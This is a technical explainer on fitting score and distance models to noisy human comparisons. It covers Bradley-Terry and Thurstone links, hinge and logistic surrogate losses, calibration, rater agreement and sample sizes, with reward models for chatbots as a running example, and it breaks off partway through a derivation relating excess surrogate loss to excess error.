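# Learning from noisy human comparisons: losses, sample sizes and independence in preference and distance models

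## The questions raters answer and what the learner tries to get right

Learning from comparisons is a part of statistics and machine learning in which people, called raters, answer simple questions about items and an algorithm fits a numerical model to their answers. The items can be dishes, photographs, search results or chatbot replies. Each question has two possible answers, and the model is meant to predict which one a rater will give, including on questions nobody has asked yet. Psychologists began this work in the 1920s, and its most prominent use today is probably training AI chatbots. Raters misread questions, change their minds and disagree with each other, so no model can match every answer. Most of the theory concerns how to handle these unreliable answers.

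Raters answer two kinds of questions. In a pair, the rater sees two items and says which one they prefer, such as ramen or pizza for dinner tonight. In a triplet, the rater sees three items and says whether the first is more like the second or the third, such as whether ramen is more like pho or spaghetti. Because a triplet concerns similarity rather than taste, a rater who dislikes all three dishes can still answer it well.

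### Why comparisons and not scores

On some tasks, people make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one. The case for asking for scores is that a score between 0 and 100 can take a hundred values, while a comparison gives one bit, and that subtracting two scores recovers the comparison. This assumes that people compare by first scoring each item in their heads. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparing version, and then converted the scores into comparisons. When people judged which circle filled more of its box, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and converted scores 18%. For distances between cities, the error rates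 were 17% and 46%. For product taglines, where there is no true answer and "error" meant disagreement among raters, the rates were nearly the same, at 29% and 31%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

Part of the explanation is that raters use scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem, and *Material fictions*, a study of how people perceive rendered and AI-generated materials, gives this as a reason for using triplets when pooling answers from many online participants. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, both rate and compare the same works. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert compared 612 pairs on each aesthetic dimension,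 against 50 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study with eight raters, also found comparisons faster and more consistent than ratings.

Comparisons can contain fewer errors than scores and still give a worse estimate, because each comparison carries less information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk experiments, fitted one model to the scores of five workers and another to the comparisons of five others. Comparisons gave the more accurate estimate in two of the three tasks. Scores did better for counting spelling mistakes, where the two formats were closest in noise. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats first on a few questions with known answers.

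Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Lambert (2026), in a textbook of the same title, point out that picking the better of two chatbot replies is much easier than writing the ideal reply, which is often the alternative. Lambert adds that developers commonly train on rankings. Even where raters can mark an answer as much better or slightly better, training often uses only which answer won.

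Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that recording only which response wins is the wrong way to collect data. Correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a typo may both win nearly every comparison, so the wins alone do not show which improvement matters more when training cannot deliver both. They prove that no algorithm restricted to such data can always pick the language model its developer would most prefer. They instead ask raters how much they would pay for the improvement, which took roughly 6–10% longer per question. The theorem matters for anyone who must trade improvements on one prompt against improvements on another, but the order of the two items is enough for the more modest goal of predicting the answer to the next comparison.

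### From an answer to a gap

The simplest model of preference gives every item a number. For a pair (A, B) with scores s(A) and s(B), define the gap as

g = s(A) − s(B).

The model predicts A when the gap is positive and B when it is negative. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the gaps, so comparisons alone cannot produce an absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues had to bring back some ratings to get one. In the chatbot case, the item is a reply together with its prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which two language models were asked about the South African president. One reply was "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second, so a good scoring model should give it the higher score.

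For triplets the model computes distances. With reference item h and candidates i and j, the gap is

g = d²(h, j) − d²(h, i),

which is positive when i is the closer one. Some papers subtract in the opposite order and code the answers to match. Squaring does not change which candidate is nearer, and it makes the algebra easier. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, describe each item by a vector x of features and use a Mahalanobis metric, d²(x, x') = (x − x')ᵀM(x − x'). The learner has to find the matrix M, which must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no squared distance comes out negative.

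A pair turns into a triplet once the rater has a place among the items. The idea comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Represent the rater by an ideal point u, the imaginary item that this person would like best, and suppose that the rater prefers whichever real item lies closer to it. "Do you prefer i or j?" then has the same form as "is u more like i or like j?", with the rater in the place of the reference item. Under ordinary Euclidean distance the gap expands to

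‖x_j − u‖² − ‖x_i − u‖² = ‖x_j‖² − ‖x_i‖² + 2uᵀ(x_i − x_j).

The term ‖u‖² cancels. If someone's ideal coffee has two spoons of sugar and they are offered cups with one spoon and with four, the squared distances are 1 and 4, the gap is 3, and the model predicts that they choose the one-spoon cup. A score that only rises or only falls with sugar cannot represent this person, who prefers more sugar up to two spoons and less beyond that. The ideal-point model is still a score model, with s(x) = −‖x − u‖².

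In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) apply the same link to chatbots and treat a difference of two rewards as a stand-in for a difference of squared distances to the rater's ideal point. They acknowledge that a reward need not behave like a distance.

The equivalence is only one of form, because in a real triplet the reference item is given, whereas the learner must infer an ideal point from the answers. *As you like it* (2018) studies this problem of locating a person from paired comparisons. The distance that underlies people's preferences may also differ from the one that underlies their judgments of similarity. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) modelled the preferences of 48 people among 37 colours, using a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. Ideal points predicted the preferences markedly worse with that space's own distance than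 with a distance fitted to the preferences.

### What counts as an error

Code the rater's answer as a label y, equal to +1 for the first option (A in a pair, i in a triplet) and −1 for the second. The product z = y·g is the signed gap. It is positive when the model agrees with the rater and negative when it does not. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, with a gap of exactly zero counting as a disagreement. Its expected value on a new question and a new answer is the misclassification risk,

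R = P(y·g ≤ 0),

and this is what the learner would like to make small.

The error rate usually cannot be zero. If 75% of raters choose A on some question, a model that predicts A errs 25% of the time, the lowest rate possible. A model that predicts B errs 75% of the time, and one that imitates the raters by choosing A at random 75% of the time errs 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. More generally, if η is the probability that the answer to a given question is +1, the best predictor errs on that question with probability min(η, 1 − η). The noise floor is the average of this quantity over all questions.

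In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) collected 1.87 million triplet answers about photographs of materials such as wool, brass and soil. They put 1,200 of the triplets to raters 60 times each. From the spread of the repeated answers, they estimated that no single model of the pooled raters could predict more than 73.84% of individual answers, which gives a noise floor of about 26%. Their own model predicted 71.86%, two points below the estimated limit, so it was close to the best possible even though it missed more than a quarter of the answers.

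Published work more often reports the rate at which two raters agree, which is generally lower than the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. On a question that splits raters p to 1 − p, two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a 75/25 split this is 62.5%, while the best predictor is right 75% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among human raters on 300 pairs of language-model answers, and cites a range of 60–75% for comparison. Ignoring ties, 80% agreement is consistent with a noise floor of 11% if every question splits about 89 to 11, or with a floor of 20% if raters are unanimous on 60% of the questions and evenly divided on the rest.

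Some of the noise comes from raters changing their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons of AI answers after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were consistent in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect people to be less consistent when two answers seem close in quality.

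### Learning from a finite set of answers

The learner does not know η and so cannot compute the risk. It can compute the average loss on the n questions that raters have answered,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ loss(y_k·g_k),

and choose, from some class of models, the one with the lowest average. This is empirical risk minimisation. For a model fixed in advance the average is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. For the model that wins the search it is too optimistic, because part of the reason it won is luck on these particular answers.

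The standard theory assumes that the training questions and the new ones are drawn at random from the same distribution, that labels are independent of each other given the questions, and that some model in the class predicts the more likely answer to every question. Jain and colleagues and *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both work in this setting. Jain and colleagues draw triplets from a fixed collection of items, so a new question is a new combination of the same items. Tatli and colleagues instead draw new items for every triplet, so their guarantees cover items that were not in the training data.

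The third assumption is easy to violate. If most raters prefer ramen to pizza, most prefer pizza to curry and most prefer curry to ramen, no three scores reproduce all three majorities. Even the best score model then makes more errors than noise alone would cause. Excess risk measures how much worse a fitted model does than the best attainable, so a claim about it has to specify whether "best" means the best model in the class or the best of any kind.

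The simplest case has a single question and many raters. Empirical risk minimisation then amounts to a majority vote, since predicting the more popular answer makes the fewest errors on the sample. How many answers does it take before the vote is trustworthy? Let p > ½ be the probability of the more likely answer. The vote fails only if that answer's share of the sample, which should be near p, drops to ½ or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far the average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

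P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

For a failure probability of at most 5%, it is enough that

n ≥ ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²).

With a 75/25 split this is 3.00/0.125, or about 24 answers. With a 60/40 split it is 3.00/0.02, or about 150. The bound is cautious, and exact binomial sums show that 9 and 67 answers suffice. By either calculation, the number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, so close questions need many more. All these numbers assume independent answers, and raters who share a misunderstanding supply fewer independent answers than the raw count suggests. Collecting more answers also doesn't lower the noise floor. With a 75/25 split, a thousand answers establish that A is the more popular choice, but the next rater still has a one-in-four chance of picking B.

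Collecting even 24 answers to every question is impractical, let alone 150. According to Whitfill and Slocum, preference datasets for language models typically contain one comparison for each pair of replies. Learning from so few answers is still possible because the questions overlap. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs but need only 50 scores, so each answer about a painting also gives information about the other 48 pairs in which it appears.

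### Replacing the count of errors

With many items, finding the model with the fewest errors is a hard computation. The 0-1 loss is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. A small change in a score therefore usually leaves the count of errors exactly the same, and the slope gives an optimiser no hint of which way to go. When each item has its own free score, the task is to order the items so that the order contradicts as few answers as possible, a problem known to be NP-hard. Tatli and colleagues call minimising the 0-1 loss intractable and do what nearly everyone does, which is to minimise a convex function of the signed gap in its place. Such a function is a surrogate loss. The two most common are

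hinge: max(0, 1 − z)

logistic: ln(1 + e^(−z)).

The hinge loss falls linearly until the signed gap reaches 1 and is zero from there on. The logistic loss falls smoothly toward zero but never reaches it. It corresponds to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of an answer is a logistic function of the gap.

| Signed gap z | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
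| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The hinge and logistic losses are both larger for a bad mistake than for a narrow one, and both are still positive for a narrow success. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate. The same holds for the logistic loss after dividing it by ln 2. Calibration is the separate question of whether the model with the lowest surrogate loss also predicts the more likely answer.

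### Where the data comes from

Perception researchers use triplets to map what people see as alike. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* puts the number of possible triplets among 1,854 everyday objects at 1.06 billion, yet 1.46 million answers were enough for a model whose predictions came close to the noise ceiling. Those raters picked the odd one out of three objects, which gives two triplet answers at once. If they pick the spoon from a cat, a dog and a spoon, then the cat is more like the dog than the spoon, and the dog is more like the cat than the spoon. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such answers to bring computer-vision models closer to human judgment. They started from a teacher model that predicted 61.7% of the answers,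 where the human ceiling was 66.67% and guessing would give 33%. In retrieval, raters may judge which of two images better fits a search query, one of the seven tasks that Shah and colleagues tried, or which product most resembles the one a shopper is looking at. Reward models are the best-funded use. A developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, fits a score to the raters' choices, and then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, so errors in the fitted score can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

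## Choosing a model of how raters err

Fitting scores or distances to raters' answers requires an assumption about how raters err. A weak assumption is more likely to be true, but it may only be enough to predict which answer is more common. Recovering the sizes of the scores or distances requires a stronger assumption.

### Assuming only that the more common answer is right

The weakest assumption in common use is that raters are more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one on every question. The flip rate on a question is then min(η, 1 − η), where η is again the probability of the answer +1. This rate can be 2% on one question and 45% on the next, with no rule connecting the two.

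For questions of taste this holds almost by definition, since the learner is meant to predict what most raters prefer. The assumption is riskier for questions of fact. Most people would probably guess that New York is further north than Rome, but it is slightly further south, and asking a thousand more people would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

This is enough to predict answers, because the best prediction depends only on whether each η is above or below ½. Recovering scores requires more. If most raters prefer ramen to pizza and pizza to curry, the scores 2, 1 and 0 fit those preferences as well as 100, 1 and 0 do. A formula for the scores narrows the possibilities. When each score is a weighted sum of an item's features, enough varied questions determine the weights up to a common factor. The same is true of the entries of a Mahalanobis matrix.

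### One flip rate for every question

A more restrictive model has a single flip rate e, below ½, for all questions. It suits careless clicking, which has little to do with what the question is. Suppose that a fitted model picks the wrong answer on a fraction r of questions. It disagrees with a rater whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r.

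With e = 16% and r = 5%, the model disagrees with raters 19.4% of the time. The model with the fewest disagreements also has the fewest true errors, and a developer who knows e can calculate r from the measured disagreement. This calculation fails if the flip rate varies, because a mistake on a nearly even question hardly raises the disagreement.

The model also assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, which would be false if raters tended to favour whichever reply came first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found little sign of this bias in NVIDIA's public dataset of about 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. On a scale from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second much better), the average answer was −0.003.

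*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that adds a constant flip rate to HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. The experimenters swapped the chosen and rejected replies at random in up to half of the pairs and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A reward model built on the language model DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average signed gap shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for a second model, Gemma-2-2B.

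Swapping a fraction c of the labels changes an answer probability p to c + (1 − 2c)p, which stays on the same side of ½ as long as c is below ½. A reply that used to win 90% of the time wins 82% of the time after 10% of the labels are swapped, and 66% after 30% are swapped. The best prediction is still that this reply wins, but the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a Bradley-Terry model treats as the gap between the two replies' scores, fall from 2.20 to 1.52 and then to 0.66. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this drop.

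*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li that also suggests moderate flip rates need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. The paper adds that graded answers can contain errors other than flips, since a rater may pick the right reply but misjudge how much better it is.

### Letting the noise depend on the gap

Raters probably err more often when two options are close, and recent data on chatbot replies weakly support this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that raters were 15 points more consistent when repeating strong preferences than slight ones, and then tested its models only on the strong ones. But with just 75 repeated comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

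*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses far more data. It audits the NVIDIA dataset by hiding one annotator's answer and testing whether the strength of the others' preferences predicts it. The hidden answer pointed the same way 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong. But a good part of this difference probably comes from how the data was filtered. Wang and colleagues had already dropped every pair whose three retained answers were more than two steps apart, so a hidden answer could hardly oppose two strong ones, and agreement in the strong group was 100%.

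A link function F gives the probability of the answer +1 as F(g), where g is the gap. F rises from 0 to 1, and F(−g) = 1 − F(g), so both answers are equally likely when the gap is zero. The flip rate is F(−|g|), which is ½ for a tie and falls towards zero as |g| grows.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the normal link in 1927. In his model, each time a rater looks at an item, they get an impression equal to its score plus normally distributed noise, and they choose the item with the stronger impression. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with standard deviation τ, so the rater picks A with probability Φ(g/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

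Noise changes more answers when it is large relative to the gap between the two items being compared. A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) scores each item on 20 random features and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the gap. The paper describes about 30% of the pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noise could change the answer. With those settings, though, a typical gap is about 6.3, more than twelve times the noise's standard deviation, so the noise should change only about 2.5% of the answers.

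The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952 and starts from a positive strength p for each item. The probability that A beats B is p_A/(p_A + p_B), so an item three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as p = e^s and dividing top and bottom by e^s(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) = σ(g),

where g = s(A) − s(B) and σ is the logistic function. Because σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g), the probability of the answer that the rater actually gave is σ(z), where z is the signed gap. If the n answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of these terms, which is the likelihood. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n turns it into

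(1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−z_k)),

which is the average logistic loss. Minimising that loss and choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable are therefore the same thing. Lambert notes that papers on reward models print the loss both in this form and as −ln σ(z), and that the two are equal.

Adding a constant c to every score changes none of this, because (s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) is still g. It multiplies every strength p by e^c, which cancels from the fraction. A common way to fix the constant is to make the scores average zero. When raters compare chatbot replies to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, so the comparisons alone cannot determine whether a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to another. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that when scores are weighted sums of features, the data determine only the weights that affect differences between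 replies. The length of the prompt, for example, is the same for both replies and drops out.

Under Bradley-Terry, multiplying the scores changes the predicted preferences. For example, doubling every gap between scores turns a 75% preference into a 90% one. Bradley-Terry therefore fixes the scale of the scores, which the weaker assumptions did not.

The logistic and normal links are hard to tell apart on close questions. The table uses normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, which makes the two curves nearly match where the choice probability is near one half.

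| Gap | Flip rate, logistic link | Flip rate, normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 28% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

When two items' scores differ by 6, a rater is about twelve times less likely to choose the lower-scored item under Thurstone's normal link than under Bradley-Terry's logistic link. A careless wrong answer to an easy question therefore distorts a Thurstone fit more than a Bradley-Terry fit.

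If the link function is known, we can recover the sizes of score gaps as well as their order. For example, if 75% of raters choose A over B, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The same step turns triplet answers into differences of squared distances. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the gaps unchanged, but a Mahalanobis metric has no such free constant because the distance from an item to itself must be zero. The recovered sizes are in units of noise, so if the raters become more careless, every gap shrinks even though their tastes haven't changed. This matters for reward models because training a chatbot to earn a high average score uses the sizes of the scores, not only their order.

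A drawback of the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models is that how often A beats B and B beats C determines how often A must beat C. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, both odds are 3 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model gives 91%. If A actually beats C only 75% of the time, both models are wrong about the probabilities, even though the order A, B, C is correct.

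### Estimating the flip rate from repeated answers

Asking two raters the same questions gives a rough estimate of the noise. If each errs independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e², and so e = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

For agreement of 73%, the square root of 0.46 is 0.678, and the flip rate comes out at 16%.

The lowest average flip rate consistent with 73% agreement between independent raters is 16%. If some questions are harder than others, the true average is higher. Two raters disagree on a question with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is the flip rate for that question. This is at least e when e is at most ½, so the average flip rate cannot exceed the 27% rate of disagreement. It is therefore between 16% and 27%, depending on how evenly difficulty is spread across the questions.

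Adding a third rater doesn't narrow that range. When three raters choose between two options, either all three pairs of raters agree or exactly one pair does, so the average agreement between pairs already determines the share of unanimous questions. Measuring how the flip rate varies requires many answers to the same question, such as the 60 per triplet that Schmidt and colleagues collected.

Shared mistakes are a worse problem. If both raters mistake length for quality, they will both choose the longer reply even when it is worse, and the formula will count their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

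Raters may also differ in how often they err. With flip rates e₁ and e₂ that do not vary by question, the formula becomes

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

and three raters are then enough to test the idea that they all have the same right answers in mind. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, gives the necessary figures. Its second rater agreed with the first on 61.2% of comparisons and with the third on 62.6%. If all three were noisy judges of the same thing, the first and third would have to agree at least 52.8% of the time, but they agreed only 49.1% of the time. A shortfall of under four points may be chance. The paper attributes the low agreement to real differences in preference and observes that these two raters were also the furthest apart demographically, though a single pair of people is weak evidence for that.

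### How often raters agree in practice

Agreement between raters in recent preference data ranges from little better than chance to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked and which answers they kept. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each of more than 5,000 pairs of long AI-written research reports. They first removed the weak reports to make the choices hard, so the same experts would probably have agreed more often on an ordinary mix of reports.

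In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts chose between AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. On 400 such questions, a second expert from a similar field made the same choice as the first 82% of the time, while experts who repeated their own comparisons after at least two weeks made the same choice again 94% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random slips, the two figures would be about equal, because asking a second expert would be no different from asking the first one again. The 12-point gap suggests that experts hold different and fairly stable views, unless some of them remembered their earlier choices. The gap was 18 points in the humanities and social sciences and 4 in healthcare.

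Stable disagreement of this kind counts as noise in a model that gives everyone the same scores, but not in a model of each person's preferences. When raters fall into groups with opposed tastes, a single set of scores may suit none of them. Random slips are noise in either model, and they can be more common than they were among these experts. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were far less consistent after only three days.

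The *SciArena* platform also collects votes from the wider research community, and its creators reviewed a sample of these votes. Of the 133 they felt able to judge, they considered 9% wrong and another 17% acceptable but debatable. This review estimates the flip rate more directly than agreement does, although it relies on the reviewers being right.

Some published agreement rates cannot be used in the formula because it allows only two answers. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. They agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, across 3,888 pairs with at least two reviews. Votes this noisy can still produce a stable ranking if there are enough of them. When the researchers repeatedly recomputed the ranking of AI systems with half of the experts left out, its correlation with the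 full ranking averaged 0.98.

At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.890 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises large differences more heavily. They collected three to five answers per pair and kept the three that agreed best, which can create agreement by itself. If five raters each chose between two options by tossing a coin, at least three would always give the same answer, so the three answers kept would agree perfectly. The filter may well improve the training data, but it makes the figure useless for estimating how often a rater errs.

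An early language-model study falls between these extremes. The people who compared replies for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### When Bradley-Terry is the wrong model

Developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model without checking whether it suits their data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and assume nothing about scores. For them a dataset is a distribution P over a prompt x, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. It encodes how often raters see each pair of replies and, for each pair, the probability that y beats y′:

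ω(y beats y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

This is the share of the pair's appearances in which raters chose reply y. It equals η in the weakest assumption and is defined for any comparison data, whether or not scores exist.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can reproduce these probabilities exactly when they could have come from a simple process: given the prompt, draw a chosen reply from one distribution, p₊, and a rejected reply from another, p₋, independently of each other. Under that process the odds that y beats y′ are

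p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)),

which is a ratio of one number for y to one number for y′, as Bradley-Terry requires. The score of a reply is ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Suppose that there are three replies, that the rejected one is equally likely to be any of them, and that the chosen one is A, B or C with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, and A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, so the odds multiply as they should.

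The two replies in a pair need not be drawn independently, because Bradley-Terry restricts only how raters' answers to each pair split, not how often each pair appears. Real datasets, for example, rarely pair a reply with itself, though independent draws sometimes would.

Developers can also make the condition true by design, drawing good replies from one generator and bad replies from another. But the score then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a given reply. If the good generator also writes longer replies, length will raise the score.

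If no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the probabilities, training on the logistic loss still leads somewhere definite. For one pair with true probability ω and model probability q, the expected loss is

−ω ln q − (1 − ω) ln(1 − q) = H(ω) + KL(ω‖q).

The entropy H(ω) comes from the raters' noise, and no choice of scores can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ω ln(ω/q) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q equals ω and positive otherwise. The average loss over the data is therefore a constant plus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. With more data, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model that minimizes this average divergence, weighting each pair by how often raters see it.

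The choice of pairs can therefore change the fitted scores. Suppose 75% of raters prefer ramen to pizza, 75% prefer pizza to curry, and 75% prefer curry to ramen. If raters see all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives the dishes equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. If raters never compare curry with ramen, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that 90% of raters prefer ramen to curry, when only 25% do.

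Pukdee and colleagues tested the result in a simulation with 16 items, where a small neural network defined the true scores, all between −1 and 1. In one version the answers followed Bradley-Terry. In the other, they changed the win probabilities for individual pairs but kept each item's expected number of wins the same. The best-fitting scores depend on those expected wins, so both versions had the same best-fitting scores.

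They then trained networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. The typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when Bradley-Terry was right, and from 0.25 to 0.07 when it was wrong. But at the largest sample, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and 6.6 when it was wrong. The error of 6.6 was still falling slowly, from 7.2 at a quarter of the data, so it is probably a little above the limit it would reach with unlimited comparisons. The theory guarantees that this limit is above zero. Pukdee and colleagues also show that larger gaps and better-connected comparisons help the learner get the order right.

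It is hard to check in advance whether a real dataset meets the condition. Standard tests of independence work for a few variables, but Pukdee and colleagues expect them to work poorly on anything as complex as text. They name one warning sign, that someone made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. The chosen answer then depends on the rejected one even once the prompt is fixed, so Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model, though not necessarily. If each edited answer appears only beside its own draft, no chain of comparisons can produce conflicting odds. But the edited version then wins every time, and no finite gap between the two answers' scores gives a probability of 100%.

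## Choosing a loss: from the error rate to hinge and logistic

Anyone who believes the Bradley-Terry model can use the logistic loss, because minimising its average is the same as maximising the likelihood. A developer who doubts the model and only wants to predict the more common answer needs another reason to choose the logistic loss, the hinge loss or any other convex function of the signed gap.

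### An upper bound on the error rate

The simplest reason to trust a surrogate loss is that it is never less than the 0-1 loss. A model with an expected hinge loss of 0.03 therefore errs on at most 3% of questions.

The logistic loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss only after division by ln 2, because at a signed gap of zero it equals 0.693 while the 0-1 loss is 1. The division scales every model's loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

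The argument weakens as soon as raters err. Suppose 75% of raters prefer ramen to pizza and a model gives ramen a lead of g. The expected hinge loss is

0.75·max(0, 1 − g) + 0.25·max(0, 1 + g),

which equals 1 − g/2 for gaps between −1 and 1, and 0.25(1 + g) for larger gaps. The lowest value is 0.5, at g = 1. So even for the best possible model the upper bound guarantees only an error rate of 50% or less, which tossing a coin would achieve, when the model's actual error rate is 25%. The rescaled logistic loss does worse still, since its lowest value on this question is 0.81.

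In general, the lowest attainable hinge risk on each question is 2·min(η, 1 − η), so the average is twice the noise floor. Heavy noise is common in comparison data. Schmidt and colleagues estimated a noise floor of about 26% for their triplets, so no model of those answers could have an expected hinge loss below about 0.52.

*A note on margin-based loss functions in classification* (2004) also objects that the fact that a surrogate loss is never below the 0-1 loss cannot explain the statistical behaviour of methods that minimise the surrogate. A better justification would show that the model with the lowest surrogate loss also predicts the more common answer, even when that loss is large.

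### Calibration

Take one question, with probability η of the answer +1, and let φ be the surrogate loss. A model that assigns the gap g has expected loss

C(g) = ηφ(g) + (1 − η)φ(−g).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call φ calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest C attainable with a gap of zero or of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest C overall. Minimising a calibrated loss separately for each question therefore always gives the more likely answer.

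For a convex loss, they reduce this to an easily checked condition: φ must be differentiable at zero and have a negative slope there. The slope of C at g = 0 is then (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above ½, this slope is negative, so a small positive gap has a lower expected loss than a gap of zero and, because C is convex, than any negative gap. If η is below ½, the same argument holds with the signs of the gaps reversed. The hinge loss has slope −1 at zero and the logistic loss −½, so both are calibrated. The hinge loss's corner at z = 1 doesn't affect this, because the condition only concerns zero.

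A convex loss can lie above the 0-1 loss and still fail this test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2z) for negative z and e^(−z) for positive z. It equals 1 at zero and falls as z increases, but it has a corner at zero, with slope −2 on the left and −1 on the right. Suppose 60% of raters prefer ramen. Raising the gap slightly above zero lowers the loss on their answers at a rate of 0.6 × 1 but raises the loss on the other 40% at a rate of 0.4 × 2, so the total goes up. Lowering the gap below zero also raises the total. The best gap is therefore zero, and a developer who minimised this loss would not learn which option most raters prefer on any question where they split less than two to one.

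### From excess loss to excess error

Calibration describes the exact minimiser, but a model fitted to finite data only approximates it. So it helps to know how much the error rate can exceed the noise floor when the surrogate risk exceeds its minimum by a given amount. We can work this out in three steps.

First, predicting the less likely answer to a question raises the probability of error from min(η, 1 − η) to max(η, 1 − η), an increase of |2η − 1|. On a 75/25 question this is 50 points, and on a 51/49 question only 2. (A model with a gap of exactly zero has to name one of the answers here. The result fails if a tie counts as wrong whichever answer the rater gives.)

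Second, a gap of the wrong sign has an expected surrogate loss of at least C(0), because C is convex and its minimum lies on the other side of zero. A wrong prediction therefore costs at least C(0) minus the lowest value of C. For the hinge loss this is

1 − 2·min(η, 1 − η) = |2η − 1|,

exactly the increase in the probability of error. For the logistic loss it is ln 2 minus the entropy of the rater's answer, which is never less than ½(2η − 1)².

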